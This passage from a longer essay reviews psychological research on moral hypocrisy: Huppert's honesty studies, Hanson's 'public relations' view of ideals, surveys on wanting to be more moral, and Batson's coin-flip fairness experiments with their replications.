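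An honest hypocrite thus avoids most of Anna's 40. How much confessing helps him probably depends on what he wants to do next. *On the Perception of Moral Standing to Blame* (2025) found that admitting wrongdoing or expressing guilt had only a "mild but significant" effect on whether people thought a hypocrite was entitled to blame others. Some hypocrites avoid harsher judgment without confessing. Jordan and Sommers (2022) conclude from a review of the research, *When does moral engagement risk triggering a hypocrite penalty?*, that hypocrites aren't always judged more harshly than ordinary wrongdoers.

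### Why it pays to overstate an ideal

Honesty is a useful case because many people praise it but few claim to practise it perfectly. In *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (2023), Huppert, Herzog and colleagues asked 154 people in a university laboratory for their views on lying. Only 10% said that lying is never okay, and 6% said that they never lie, but 29% said they would call lying "never okay" if they were trying to gain the public's trust. Among 166 American government officials, 52% said privately that lying is never okay and 58% would say so in public, a difference that could be due to chance.

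Audiences tend to prefer absolutists who lie over people who admit that they sometimes lie, and the people who would overstate their view seem to understand this. Huppert and colleagues also tested reactions to a politician who took no stance, which shows where the absolutists' advantage comes from. In their experiment, 564 participants rated their willingness to vote for him on a seven-point scale, before and after learning that he had lied about his campaign funding.

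| What the politician said about lying | Before the lie came out | After |
|---|---|---|
| It is never okay | 4.80 | 3.05 |
| Nothing | 4.72 | 3.24 |
| It is sometimes okay | 2.41 | 1.86 |

The politician gained almost nothing over silence by promising perfect honesty, but he lost about half his support by admitting to flexibility. We would expect this if stigma matters more than honour for a common ideal. The penalty for hypocrisy was also small. When exposed, the absolutist lost 1.75 points and the silent politician lost 1.48, so having preached honesty added only about a quarter of a point to the loss, a risk Anna would happily take.

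In another experiment, 598 people played a game for money in which they decided whether to rely on a message from someone with an incentive to lie. They relied on it 46% of the time if the sender had said that lying is never okay, 45% if he had said "rarely", and 29% if he had said "sometimes". Whether the sender had actually lied in an earlier game made no significant difference, but that lie had helped another player at the sender's expense, and people might be less forgiving of a selfish lie. Senders who said "rarely" were trusted about as much as those who said "never", so people who want to be trusted may need to claim only a high standard rather than perfection.

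These results are consistent with the kind treatment of honest hypocrites. The flexible politician is also candid, but says the behaviour is sometimes fine, whereas the honest hypocrite still says it is wrong. The safest course for someone's reputation may therefore be to endorse a high standard and admit to falling short of it. A sincere but weak-willed person would say the same thing, so the colleague's rueful confession that he "knows" eating meat is wrong doesn't show which sort of person he was.

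Professing ideals may also protect people suspected of wrongdoing. Lönnqvist, Rilke and Walkowitz (2015), in *On why hypocrisy thrives*, report that moral posturing can deter punishment by creating reasonable doubt. If so, Anna's talk of generosity earns her goodwill and also makes her friends less likely to punish her when they notice something suspicious, because they will be less sure that she did anything wrong.

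### Robin Hanson's public relations department

So far the speakers could have been calculating all this deliberately. Robin Hanson thinks most of them aren't, and that the calculation is part of how human minds work. In *Resolving Your Hypocrisy*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he compares the conscious mind to a company's public relations department, which looks for a coherent story in which the company acted from high motives and gets that story into the official records. The department can influence policy somewhat by warning the boss that a plan will look bad, but profits matter more. Hanson says we consciously tell high-minded stories about actions that usually have other causes, though we sometimes make real sacrifices to keep the story true when our image is important enough. He guesses that people who had to be more honest would mostly admit to low motives instead of acquiring high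 ones.

In *A Tale Of Two Tradeoffs*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that this is difficult in practice, because it is hard enough to hold one coherent set of opinions, let alone one for show and another for making decisions. His solution depends on the difference between "near" and "far" thinking. Near thinking is detailed and deals with what is close, real and likely, such as how to pay this month's rent. Far thinking is sketchy and abstract, and deals with the distant future, hypothetical cases and basic values. Mistakes in far thinking usually have smaller practical consequences, but other people care a good deal about our basic values. People could therefore save effort by using far thinking to manage their image and near thinking to make decisions. Hanson thinks this explains why people say they care about distant future generations but don't save money for them.

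His other examples include people who say they want to lose weight but don't exercise more or eat less. A commenter objected that dieters are usually well aware of the conflict and would themselves benefit most from the diet, so they are a poor example of managing one's image. The objection seems right, and it suggests that some gaps between near and far thinking are ordinary weakness of will.

If Hanson is even partly right, the question "What kind of person do you wish you were?" is a poor basis for an extrapolation, because it is very abstract and nobody is likely to check the answer.

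In *Toward Honest Ideals*, a further Overcoming Bias post, he lists the conditions under which he thinks we probably favour our ideals more. They fall roughly into five groups:

- Following the ideal is cheap. We are talking and not acting, the act costs little, or the ideal recommends what we wanted to do anyway.
- We are unlikely to be caught out, because nobody will compare our words with our later acts, or because experience hasn't yet made us notice our own hypocrisy.
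- The audience is good. People can see and remember what we do, they can credibly tell others and want to, they can reward us soon, there are many of them or they matter to us, and they happen to like the ideal.
- We have more to gain from making an impression. We speak well, we have attractive partners or allies on our minds, or we are of an age and attractiveness to win some.
- We are thinking abstractly, or are good at it.

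Hanson argues that a pattern this detailed looks more like a plan to weigh the benefits to our image against the drawbacks than like random distraction from our ideals. If a company protected the environment only when the publicity was worth more than the expense, we would call its environmentalism cynical, even if its spokespeople believed every word they said and no single employee knew the whole plan. He is "tempted to say" the same about human beings, that we are built to "only care about our ideals to the extent that" they make others like us enough to outweigh what we give up for them.

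The company analogy is good, and it shows that believing what we say is not enough to make it sincere. But the list is weaker evidence than it looks, because sincere people also do more when an act requires little sacrifice, and weak-willed people also talk better than they act. Only some of the conditions, chiefly those about the audience, point to reputation. For those, Hanson draws on a study in which thoughts of romance made women more helpful in public but not in private, and made men more helpful where they could display heroism or dominance. Even if all the conditions hold, they show only when people favour their ideals more, whereas Hanson concludes that people care about their ideals only for what they gain by them.

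Yudkowsky replied to Hanson in the comments on *Resolving Your Hypocrisy*. He accepted that his mind is a large system that doesn't always work as he wants, and that the causes of his actions may not be what the voice in his head thinks they are. But he said his ideals were still what he had chosen them to be, and that the only consequence was that "I now need to enforce" that decision. Hanson answered that he expected many more posts on the subject, and that his initial advice was just to accept that one's motives are less ideal than one wishes.

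Yudkowsky is right that discovering what causes someone's behaviour doesn't necessarily reveal what he has chosen. Fred can learn that hatred is driving him to murder and still choose to be free of it. But Hanson's theory also covers the choice, since a public relations department can announce that it has adopted a policy and intends to enforce it. Yudkowsky's case would differ if he enforced his ideals, especially where doing so requires sacrifice and does nothing for his image. If he does enforce them there, the department is running the company, at least on those occasions, and the comparison no longer supports Hanson's conclusion.

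### Gaining from an ideal and holding it for the gain

The experiments on condemnation and honesty are good evidence that professing an ideal improves a person's reputation, at least among strangers judging invented characters or anonymous players. They don't show why anyone holds an ideal, so we can't conclude from them that people do so only for the reputation. Similarly, a nurse earns a salary, but to find out whether she nurses only for the money, we would need to know what she'd do if she no longer needed it.

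The formula for image motivation shows the same thing. A large $\gamma_a$ doesn't imply a small $v_a$, and Bénabou and Tirole assume in their model that the two vary independently from person to person. In fact, the image motive depends on some people having the real motive. If everyone were equally indifferent to giving, and everyone knew it, observers would learn nothing about a giver's generosity from a gift, and nobody could gain a reputation for generosity by giving. So not everyone can be like Anna unless listeners are badly mistaken about each other. The argument doesn't establish how many people are sincere, though, and even a few might be enough to make pretending worthwhile.

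Yu and Contreras-Huerta (2022) tested the common assumption that people who blame others for what they do themselves are signalling standards they don't really accept. They scanned the brains of 62 British adults who were deciding whether to earn money by giving someone else painful electric shocks. The participants later judged how blameworthy the same decisions were when other people made them. Those who showed more hypocritical blame also felt more conflict and guilt when they made their own decisions, according to the summary in *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (Contreras-Huerta, Yu and colleagues, 2025). This suggests that they did accept the standards they applied to others.

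The same participants also chose whether to squeeze a handle to earn rewards, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for a stranger. More hypocritical participants were less willing to work for the stranger, but about as willing as others to work for themselves. Contreras-Huerta and colleagues suggest that these participants may share the moral principles but find the effort of acting on them too unpleasant. This doesn't fit very well with the finding that the difference was clearest when the squeeze was easy and the reward was large, which is when someone with good intentions and a dislike of effort should find it easiest to help. Perhaps these participants felt guilty about harming people but didn't care much about benefiting them. The study had about 60 participants and found only correlations, so it's hard to say which explanation is right.

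Working out the gains at least helps us decide how much weight to give a professed ideal. A politician who says that lying is sometimes okay loses votes by it, so he probably means it. Likewise, a vegan who defends her ideals at a dinner for cattle ranchers is more believable than one who does so among other vegans, unless she expects to impress other vegans by telling them about it later.

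## Asking people whether they want to be more moral

The simplest way to find out whether people want to be more honest or generous is to ask them. When psychologists do this, most people say they are more interested in becoming less anxious.

In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020), Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin asked 800 people to rate their own personality traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. They also asked 958 people who knew the participants well the same questions about them. Both groups wanted less change in morally relevant traits, such as honesty, compassion and fairness, than in traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness. According to the newsletter article *Why is the Self-Help Industry so Self-Focused?*, only about 9% of people made it a priority to become more compassionate, and 3% to become more moral in general.

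Gander and Wagner (2023), in *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, found much the same in larger samples. They asked 2,792 German-speaking and 6,787 English-speaking adults about 24 "character strengths", from creativity to fairness. On average, people wanted more of all 24, including honesty and kindness, but they had a stronger wish for more hope, courage and perseverance.

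Some of the German speakers then received training in the strengths they had chosen, so their answers had consequences. Self-regulation accounted for 16% of the choices and zest for 14%, but honesty got 3%, kindness 1% and fairness less than 1%. Random choice would have given each strength about 4%. The German speakers had signed up for a programme that promised to increase their well-being, which may have made them unlikely to pick fairness. But the English speakers hadn't signed up for any training, and their wishes followed a very similar pattern.

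### What we should expect from a display

These answers complicate the worry that the self we say we wish to be is mostly for show. If Anna talks about generosity only so that people will like her, a questionnaire gives her another easy chance to do it. If most people were like Anna, we would expect them to say they strongly wish to be more moral. But an AI that took people's actual answers at face value would make them calmer and more productive, and change their morals relatively little.

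However, someone who says she wants to be more honest also admits that she isn't honest enough. Jonathan Berman, a marketing professor who studies these wishes with Sun, says in London Business School's *What's in it for me?* that admitting a moral shortcoming "requires a life reevaluation", more so than admitting to being disorganized. A person who cares only about her image may therefore do better to claim that she is already honest. So although the surveys are evidence that few people falsely claim to want to be more moral, many could still be pretending that they are already moral enough.

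A wish to change is also different from an ideal. A person's ideal is roughly where she thinks she is now plus the change she wants. Suppose Anna rates her honesty at 6 out of 7 and wants to raise it by 0.3, and rates her calmness at 3 and wants to raise it by 1.5. She wants five times as much change in calmness, but her ideal is 6.3 for honesty and only 4.5 for calmness. So people who say they want little moral improvement may still have high moral ideals, if they believe they have nearly reached them.

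That belief can't be the whole explanation, because Sun and Goodwin still found less desire for moral change after they controlled for how people rated their current traits.

### Why moral improvement is a low priority

In November 2025 Sun and Berman published *What's In It for Me?*, a paper on the reasons, with four studies and 966 British participants. They asked people, for instance, to imagine changing one trait enough to make a noticeable difference in daily life and to say what else would change as a result.

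The results ruled out the explanation that people neglect moral change because they think moral traits are harder to change than others. They also ruled out two explanations based on how central moral traits are: that people avoid moral change because it would turn them into somebody else, and that they think other changes would have more knock-on effects, as when a less anxious person becomes more sociable.

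Two explanations remained. Participants thought they were already highly moral, and that other improvements would do more for their happiness and goals. The definition of morality in the first experiment mentioned self-sacrifice, which alone might have made other improvements seem more beneficial, so Sun and Berman removed the mention from the next experiment. According to London Business School, participants apparently didn't think becoming more moral would make them worse off, only that they would gain more by improving something else.

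Gander and Wagner also found that people were less eager to change a trait the more closely it was associated with morality. But once Gander and Wagner accounted for how closely each trait was associated with well-being, the association with morality no longer reliably predicted how eager people were to change the trait.

People may have their own interests in mind even when they want to be more moral. In two studies, Sun, Joshua Wilt and colleagues asked 1,818 people to describe one change that would make them more moral (*How and Why People Want to Be More Moral*). The most common wish was to be more compassionate, and people talked more about doing good things than about giving up bad ones. Sun says in a WashU interview (*Motivations for taking the moral high ground*) that nearly half were most motivated to change for their own sake, and 16% for their family's. Participants expected fewer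 benefits from becoming more honest. PsyPost notes that the researchers asked about changes people felt motivated to make, which they may not have been trying to make.

An ideal can be sincere even if people want to live up to it for their own sake. Someone who wants to be more compassionate because she thinks it would make her happier may want it just as much if nobody would know. But "for my own sake" could also include being better liked, in which case the ideal might be about reputation.

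### Whether people are as moral as they think

If people ask for little moral improvement because they think they hardly need it, it matters whether they are right. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) asked Americans to rate themselves and the average person on 30 traits, using a seven-point scale. Participants rated themselves more honest than the average person (5.9 against 4.4 on average) but less sociable (4.3 against 5.0).

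Some gap between the two ratings is reasonable. We know much less about strangers than about ourselves, so it makes sense to place them nearer the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay tried to subtract this reasonable part. They first measured how closely each participant's self-ratings resembled everybody else's, which indicates how well participants could guess what others are like from what they know of themselves. They then calculated which self-ratings would have been consistent with the participant's ratings of the average person, and treated the difference between these and the actual self-ratings as irrational. This irrational part made up more than 90% of the gap for moral traits. Of the 270 people in the analysis, 90% inflated their moral traits in this sense, compared with 81% for traits such as competence and 50% for sociability.

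This is good evidence that people's ratings of themselves and others are inconsistent, but it doesn't show that they rate themselves too highly, since they might be rating others too low. Tappin and McKay point out that there are many ways to be a moral person, so most people's claims to good character may be about equally legitimate. The mistake would then be to deny other people the same latitude.

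Other evidence also suggests that self-ratings are unreliable. *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness* (Sun and Schwitzgebel, 2025) cites a study of prisoners who rated themselves above the average member of the community for honesty, kindness and every other prosocial trait on the list except obeying the law. In Sun and Goodwin's study, people generally wanted to improve most where they rated themselves worst, but this was less true of moral traits. Participants' ratings of their own general morality also barely correlated with their acquaintances' ratings of them (0.15 in one sample and 0.10 in another, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

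Someone who says she has no particular wish to be more generous may be wrong about how generous she is. An extrapolation should correct this mistake, as it should other kinds of self-deception, before relying on her answer.

### Correcting for flattering answers

Researchers can reduce flattery in self-reports by promising anonymity, or at least by making sure that nothing depends on the answers. This removes the most obvious reason to exaggerate. Sun and Schwitzgebel cite evidence that the stakes matter. People who filled in a personality questionnaire for a job application claimed more sincerity (d = 0.50) and much more fairness (d = 0.86) than people who filled it in for research. A difference of 0.86 means that the average applicant claimed to be fairer than about 80% of the research participants.

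People who don't trust a promise of anonymity can answer with the help of a coin, a method known as randomized response. Suppose the statement is "I have no wish to be more generous." Each person tosses a coin in private, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If $p$ is the share of people for whom the statement is true, the share who say yes is

$$y = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}p, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 2y - 1.$$

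If 70% say yes, then about 40% have no wish to be more generous, but nobody can tell which of the people who said yes meant it. This keeps the researcher from judging individuals, but it doesn't correct for people's mistaken beliefs about themselves. Someone who sincerely but wrongly believes she wants to be more generous will give the same wrong answer with or without a coin.

Researchers can also try to identify people who flatter themselves. On impression-management scales, they ask about virtues that hardly anyone has. The Marlowe–Crowne scale, from 1960, includes the statement "I have never intensely disliked anyone." Someone who agrees with many such statements is probably presenting herself too favorably, and researchers can discount her other answers. With some later scales, researchers also try to distinguish people who knowingly mislead them from people who believe their own flattering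 answers.

On these scales, a very good person who answers truthfully gets the same score as someone who lies to look good. If 5 people in 100 really are that good and another 10 pretend to be, a third of the answers we discount come from the people whose ideals we should trust most. The scales can also miss skilful pretenders, because claiming to be perfect isn't always the best way to make a good impression. Sun and Schwitzgebel observe that calling oneself "extremely moral" can seem immodest or dishonest, and that an applicant for a sales job might strategically describe herself as only 70% honest.

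Researchers can also ask acquaintances, who have less at stake but see only part of a person's life and know less about her motives. They find dishonesty especially hard to judge, since they need to know the truth as well as what she said. People also tend to nominate acquaintances who think well of them, and whose reports are on average even more favourable than self-reports. Sun and Schwitzgebel conclude that the ideal informant knows you well but doesn't particularly like you, and such people are hard to recruit. These problems weaken the apparent support that Sun and Goodwin's participants got from their acquaintances, who wanted even less change in them than the participants themselves did.

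### Caring about morality and displaying it

Aquino and Reed (2002) designed a questionnaire that comes closer to distinguishing sincere from reputational ideals. Respondents read a list of nine traits, including being caring, fair, generous and honest, and imagine a person who has them. Some of the statements that follow measure *internalization*, or how central these traits are to the respondent's sense of self, such as "It would make me feel good to have these characteristics." Others measure *symbolization*, or how far the respondent's hobbies, clothes, reading and memberships show others that she has the traits.

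Internalization seems to predict conduct better. *How relevant for you is to be a moral person?* recounts that in Aquino and Reed's original studies, both scores predicted whether people said they volunteered, but only internalization predicted whether they actually donated.

Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, combined 111 studies that used this questionnaire or similar measures, taking the internalization score where a study reported the two scores separately. The average correlation with moral behaviour was 0.22. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 57% of the people who score above average on moral identity also behave better than average, compared with 43% of those who score below. The correlation was 0.25 in studies that relied entirely on self-reports and 0.21 when other people reported or observed the behaviour, so exaggeration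 doesn't explain much of it. People who say that being moral matters to them do behave somewhat better, which would be surprising if they were all pretending. But the correlation is too weak for us to judge whether any particular person means it.

The evidence on symbolization is more mixed. *Moral Identity and Subjective Well-Being* summarizes research in which symbolization predicts good deeds that people expect others to recognize, particularly among those who score low on internalization. We would expect Anna to behave this way. It also mentions research on charitable giving in which symbolization mattered and internalization didn't. The questionnaire's wording may partly explain these results, since someone who volunteers every weekend will truthfully report that her spare time reveals her values, even if she would rather nobody noticed.

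Internalization has its own problem, which is that almost everybody scores highly on it. It is easy to agree that it would feel good to be kind, and Anna would agree too. In the largest of three online studies in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* (Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange, 2019), 607 Americans averaged 6.2 out of 7.

These participants had to divide a five-minute task and a twenty-minute task between themselves and a stranger. They could take the short task, take the long one, or toss their own coin to decide. Each extra point of internalization raised the odds of avoiding the selfish choice of openly taking the short task by about a third. But among the 242 people who chose the coin, internalization didn't reliably predict who reported getting the short task. Dong and colleagues suggest that saying morality is important to oneself may partly be self-presentation.

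They may be right, but this result is weak support. When people toss their own coins, researchers can't tell an honest winner from a cheat, so the estimate for private behaviour is very imprecise. It is compatible with no effect and with an effect as large as the one on the public choice. In another of the three studies, a computer replaced the coin and always assigned the long task, so the researchers knew who cheated. In that study, people with higher internalization scores cheated less. Dong and colleagues think these participants worried that the researchers could trace them. But 88% of those who used the computer took the short task anyway, so most of them can't have been very worried. Internalization may have predicted honesty in this study because the researchers could measure honesty properly.

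## Testing whether people want to be fair or only to look fair

Daniel Batson doesn't think we can learn much about people's moral motives by asking about them. In a Syndicate symposium on one of his books, he explains why with an example from Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*. John Dashwood promises his dying father that he will do everything in his power for his stepmother and her daughters. He first plans to give the girls a thousand pounds each, but his wife gradually talks him down to only helping the family move and sending them fish and game. He seems to believe he is doing the right thing, and on a psychologist's questionnaire he would have said that he wanted to be generous.

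Batson therefore looks at what people do. He defines moral integrity as the motive to be moral as an end in itself, and moral hypocrisy as the motive to appear moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifice that being moral requires. Both motives lead to the same behaviour when fairness requires no sacrifice or when cheats are sure to get caught. To tell the motives apart, an experimenter needs a situation in which people gain by being unfair and can still look fair.

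### The procedure

Batson and his colleagues at the University of Kansas created such a situation in 1997, and they and others have used versions of it ever since. The philosopher Maureen Sie gives a detailed account of the experiments, as Sie (2015), in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*, and Andrew Defever repeated them with Batson's original materials, as Defever (2016), in *Social Observation and Moral Hypocrisy*. Anyone with a quiet room could run the experiment roughly as follows:

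1. Tell the participant that she and another person, whom she will never meet, will each do one task. (The other person doesn't exist.)
2. Describe the tasks. One gives her a chance to win $30 in a raffle. The other earns nothing and is rather dull.
3. Tell her that chance has picked her to decide who does which task, and that the other person won't know that anybody decided.
4. In the coin version, give her a note saying that most people think it fairest to give both an equal chance, for instance by flipping a coin. Include a coin in a sealed plastic wrapper, but make clear that she can assign the tasks however she likes.
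5. Leave her alone to write down her decision.
6. Afterwards, ask her what the most moral way to assign the tasks would have been, and have her rate from 1 to 9 how morally right her own way was.

The first study, in 1997, did not give students a coin to flip. Of 20 students, 16 gave themselves the more appealing raffle task, and only one of the 20 called that the most moral choice. Those who took it rated the morality of their decision 4.4 on average, while those who gave it away rated theirs 8.4. Most students therefore did something they admitted wasn't especially moral. This is a gap between word and deed, but it isn't hypocrisy in Batson's sense, because they made no attempt to look fair.

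### Adding a coin

When Batson added the coin, half of the students flipped it. Of those who flipped, 90% took the better task, the same share as among those who didn't. Ten students flipped, and a fair coin would favour nine or more of them only about 1% of the time.

Using the coin didn't change who got the raffle task, but it strongly affected how people felt about taking it. Students who got the task after using the coin rated their decision 7.1, compared with 3.6 for those who got it without using the coin.

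To see how much cheating this implies, suppose 100 people flip a fair coin. About 50 win the better task and 50 lose it. If 90 take the better task, including all the winners, then about 40 of the 50 losers must have ignored the result. More generally, if $s$ is the share of flippers who take the better task, the share of losers who cheat is $2s - 1$.

This is the formula for randomized response again, so we can estimate how many people cheated but can't tell who they were. Of the 90 people who took the better task, 50 won it honestly, so any one of them we accused of cheating would more likely be innocent than guilty.

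We could identify the cheats with a hidden camera, but we still wouldn't know which of the winners had integrity. If winners are like losers, 40 of the 50 honest winners would have cheated had they lost the coin flip. Only the ten losers who gave up the task showed that they would follow the coin when it went against them, and they did so only once, with a raffle ticket at stake.

One variation gives stronger evidence that appearances matter. Sie reports that when the experimenters said they would tell the other person how the decision had been made, 80% of participants used the coin, but they divided the tasks much as before. If people flipped coins because they wanted to be fair, more flipping should have made the division fairer.

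### How people cheat and still feel fair

People who cheat when alone need to look fair only to themselves. In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) considered two ways people might do this. They might misperceive what they had done, or avoid comparing it with their standards.

An unmarked coin is easy to misperceive, because someone who sees tails can decide that tails was the side she had picked for herself. To prevent this, Batson's group labelled one side as giving the better task to the participant and the other as giving it to the other person. People took the better task about as often as before, so they can't have needed the ambiguity to favour themselves.

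The experimenters hung a mirror in the room to test whether people avoid comparing their behavior with their standards. Experiments in the 1970s had found that mirrors reduce cheating, supposedly by making people more aware of themselves and of how they measure up. Batson's mirror appeared to work very well. Half of those who flipped the coin in front of it took the better task, compared with 62% of those who didn't flip.

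When the experimenters didn't first remind people that an equal chance was fair, some of the bias came back even in front of the mirror. Four of the 14 people in that condition said that the most moral thing was to take the better task themselves. Batson and his colleagues thought that people who could no longer ignore their standard had swapped it for a more convenient one. Sie suggests instead that the mirror may have helped them see more accurately which standard applied. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because people would have given the same answers under either one.

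In a second paper, *Moral hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002) tested two less damning explanations of the coin results and found support for neither. One was that participants didn't have social standards clearly in mind when they misreported the flip. The other was that, among the coin-flippers, only those who had won honestly had a high opinion of themselves.

To test the second explanation, the experimenters had to know who cheated, so they put coloured labels on the coin and watched through a tiny opening in the paper covering a window. People who cheated rated the morality of their decision 5.6, compared with 3.9 for those who had simply taken the better task. Flipping the coin apparently made people feel better about their decision even when they ignored the result. But 5.6 is barely above the middle of the scale, so the cheats hadn't fooled themselves completely.

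### Judging oneself more kindly than others

Cheats might also feel fair because they judge themselves more leniently than they judge others. In 2007 Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno tested this with a version of Batson's procedure. Some participants gave themselves the easier task and rated how fairly they had acted, while others watched somebody else do the same and rated that person. People rated their own behaviour as fairer than a stranger's, and they were similarly lenient towards members of their own group, even though the experimenters had formed the groups on a trivial basis.

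If this were a general tendency, it would help explain how someone can sincerely profess fairness and rarely notice his own lapses. But the result about groups has not held up well. Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024) repeated the study online with 610 Americans in arbitrary groups, and then with 606 Democrats and Republicans. They registered their plans in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards. *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* reports that they did not reproduce the original findings, though they did find some favouritism towards people's own group when the groups were arbitrary, and some harshness towards the other side when the groups were political. FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only attempt to repeat the study and records it as a failure.

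Some separate evidence suggests that people go easier on themselves than on others. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*, asked 150 Chinese undergraduates how acceptable various misdeeds were. Students in the control group rated the misdeeds about half a point more acceptable when they imagined being the one who committed them. The gap disappeared among students trying to remember a complicated string of letters and numbers. The researchers take this to mean that making excuses for oneself requires some mental effort, which is plausible, though the misdeeds were only imagined.

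### Whether the coin result holds up

An obvious worry about the original experiments is that only ten students flipped the coin. The 95% confidence interval for nine out of ten runs from about 55% to nearly 100%, so the true share of losers who cheat could be anywhere from one in nine to nearly all. If the result was an accident of small samples or peculiar to Kansas undergraduates, about half of flippers in larger and more varied samples should get the better task.

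Defever's is the closest replication. He consulted Batson, used the same materials and a labelled coin, and filmed 161 students at Michigan State University. They behaved as follows:

| What the student did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Took the better task without flipping | 63 | 39% |
| Gave it away without flipping | 17 | 11% |
| Flipped, won and took it | 41 | 25% |
| Flipped, lost and took it anyway | 16 | 10% |
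| Flipped and gave it away | 24 | 15% |

Of the 81 students who flipped, 57 (70%) took the better task. About 40 of the 81 should have lost the flip, so roughly two in five losers cheated. That is a lot of cheating, but about half the rate implied by Batson's 90%.

The online studies by Dong and colleagues, in which people tossed their own coins to divide a short task and a long one, had almost the same results. In one, 68% of 101 coin users reported getting the short task. In the other, preregistered study, 69% of 242 did. The participants were American adults with an average age in the thirties, so the effect isn't confined to students. Combining the three samples gives 294 out of 424, or 69%, and the formula implies that 39% of losers cheated.

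Experiments with rigged draws, in which everybody loses, have given less consistent figures. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, 88% of participants ignored the computer's draw, far above the estimate for coins. The instructions pointed out that participants would have to start their assigned task themselves, so that they would notice the opportunity to cheat, and some may have doubted that the draw was random. In a similar experiment by Sun and Yang's group, 12 of 25 students in the ordinary condition overrode the draw.

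The mirror result held up much less well. Defever suspected that mirrors might work by making people feel watched, so he put some students in front of one large mirror and surrounded others with twelve more. Among those who flipped the coin, 68% took the better task with no mirror, 73% with one and 70% with all of them. He points out that only ten people had flipped the coin in front of Batson's mirror. If the true rate was 70%, five or fewer of those ten would have taken the better task about 15% of the time by chance. So it would be unwise to conclude that self-awareness makes hypocrites honest.

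The results from Defever's students also give less support to the idea that cheats feel good about themselves. People who won the coin flip honestly and took the better task rated their decision 7.7, while cheats rated it 5.1 and people who took the task openly rated it 4.3. As in 2002, the cheats felt a little better than the openly selfish, but most of the good feeling among coin-flippers came from people who had won.

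The coin result looks real but smaller than the famous figure. Defever's study is a master's thesis, and no large preregistered replication of the original laboratory procedure seems to have appeared by late 2026. Psychologists also have many ways to study honesty without the moral framing, using people's reports of coin flips and die rolls that no one else saw.

In Defever's study, 16 students faked a fair procedure, and if the winners were like the losers, about 16 more would have done so had they lost. Together they make up roughly 20% of the sample. Nearly twice as many took the better task without pretending to be fair. Batson (2008), in *Moral masquerades*, rightly describes his results as "considerable evidence" of moral hypocrisy, but much of the unfairness in these experiments was open.

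### Were the principles clear?

Sie doubts that people who took the better task did anything wrong, even by their own standards. In her example, someone kneels to help a stranger pick up spilled groceries and notices an expensive-looking bracelet. If another helper kneels at the same moment and they both see it, grabbing it would be awkward, because each has an equal claim. But if the other helper arrives a moment later, the first has no obligation to toss a coin for it, though offering to would be kind.

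Batson's participants are arguably in the position of the helper who got there first. They are in charge only by chance, and the other person isn't present. When an experimenter asks about the most moral way to divide the tasks, participants may describe what an exemplary person would do without thinking they are obliged to do it. Sie thinks the experiments mainly show how strongly people react to anything labelled "moral", even a principle they wouldn't accept in everyday life.

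*Hypocrites or maligned cooperative participants?* (2010) argues that Batson's instructions produced the apparent hypocrisy. They invited people to pursue their own interests in private, which participants reasonably took to be allowed, and then to pay lip service to a higher standard in public. When the researchers removed either of these demands, the apparent hypocrisy disappeared.

We could separate unclear principles from hypocrisy by asking participants whether it would be *wrong* to take the better task, rather than what would be most moral. If they see nothing wrong with it, they have no reason to pretend, and most should take the task openly. That fits the 63 students in Defever's study who didn't use the coin. Only two of them called their choice the most moral one, but Sie would expect that, since a choice can be less than the most moral one without being wrong.

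That explanation doesn't fit the 16 students who lost the flip and took the better task anyway. Thirteen of them said the most moral thing was to flip a coin or give the better task away, and only three said the decision had nothing to do with morality. A person who thinks she may simply take the better task doesn't need to flip a coin first. The experimenter may have pushed some students into flipping with the note, but also wrote in it that they were free to decide as they liked.

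Sie accepts that people care a great deal about appearing moral, and that some of them deceive themselves as a result. She disagrees only with the claim that appearing moral is all they care about, and the coin experiments do not show that it is.

### Were the stakes too low?

Little was at stake, since the prize was a chance of winning $30 and the worse task was only dull. Perhaps people who would never cheat a friend out of an inheritance don't apply their ideals when the stakes are as small as a raffle ticket.

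In some experiments, Batson's group raised the stakes by telling participants that people who did badly on the worse task would get electric shocks. According to Sie, only 30% of participants then used the coin, and all of them took the better task. So people became more selfish when more was at stake, though fewer of them tried to look fair.

But the threat of shocks increased both what the participant stood to lose by being fair and the harm that unfairness would do to the other person. To find out whether low stakes explain the cheating, an experimenter should vary only the harm to the other person. The participant could still stand to gain a raffle ticket, while the other person's loss ranged from a few dull minutes to something serious. If cheating fell sharply as the harm grew, we could conclude that people's ideal of fairness covers only serious matters, and so is narrower than its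 wording, like the generous person's ideal. If people went on flipping coins and ignoring the result, hypocrisy would be the better explanation. Batson isn't optimistic. He writes that even getting people to imagine themselves in the other person's place has only limited effects.

### Did people mean to be fair until it cost them something?

Some participants may have flipped the coin in good faith, lost, and then been unable to give up the prize. In *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?* (2001), Batson and his colleague Elizabeth Thompson use the term overpowered integrity for cases where people at first intend to be moral but abandon that goal once they see what they would lose. They report evidence of both overpowered integrity and hypocrisy.

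A hypocrite, who wants only to look fair, wants to flip the coin herself so that she can ignore a result she doesn't like. Someone who wants to be fair has no objection to a flip she can't tamper with, and might even prefer one if she knows she could be tempted to cheat.

Batson's group tested this by also giving participants the option to have the experimenter flip the coin. Of those who chose to use a coin, 80% let the experimenter flip it. This is probably the best evidence from these experiments that many people who choose the coin want to be fair. They could easily have kept the chance to cheat, but they gave it up and accepted an even chance of losing the better task. The evidence isn't conclusive, because asking the experimenter to flip may also make a better impression, and Sie describes the study as unpublished.

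When the worse task came with the threat of shocks, only 25% of participants chose to have the experimenter flip the coin, and half simply gave themselves the better task. Sie quotes Batson and Thompson's conclusion that setting morality aside whenever it requires personal sacrifice is "tantamount to having no real principles at all".

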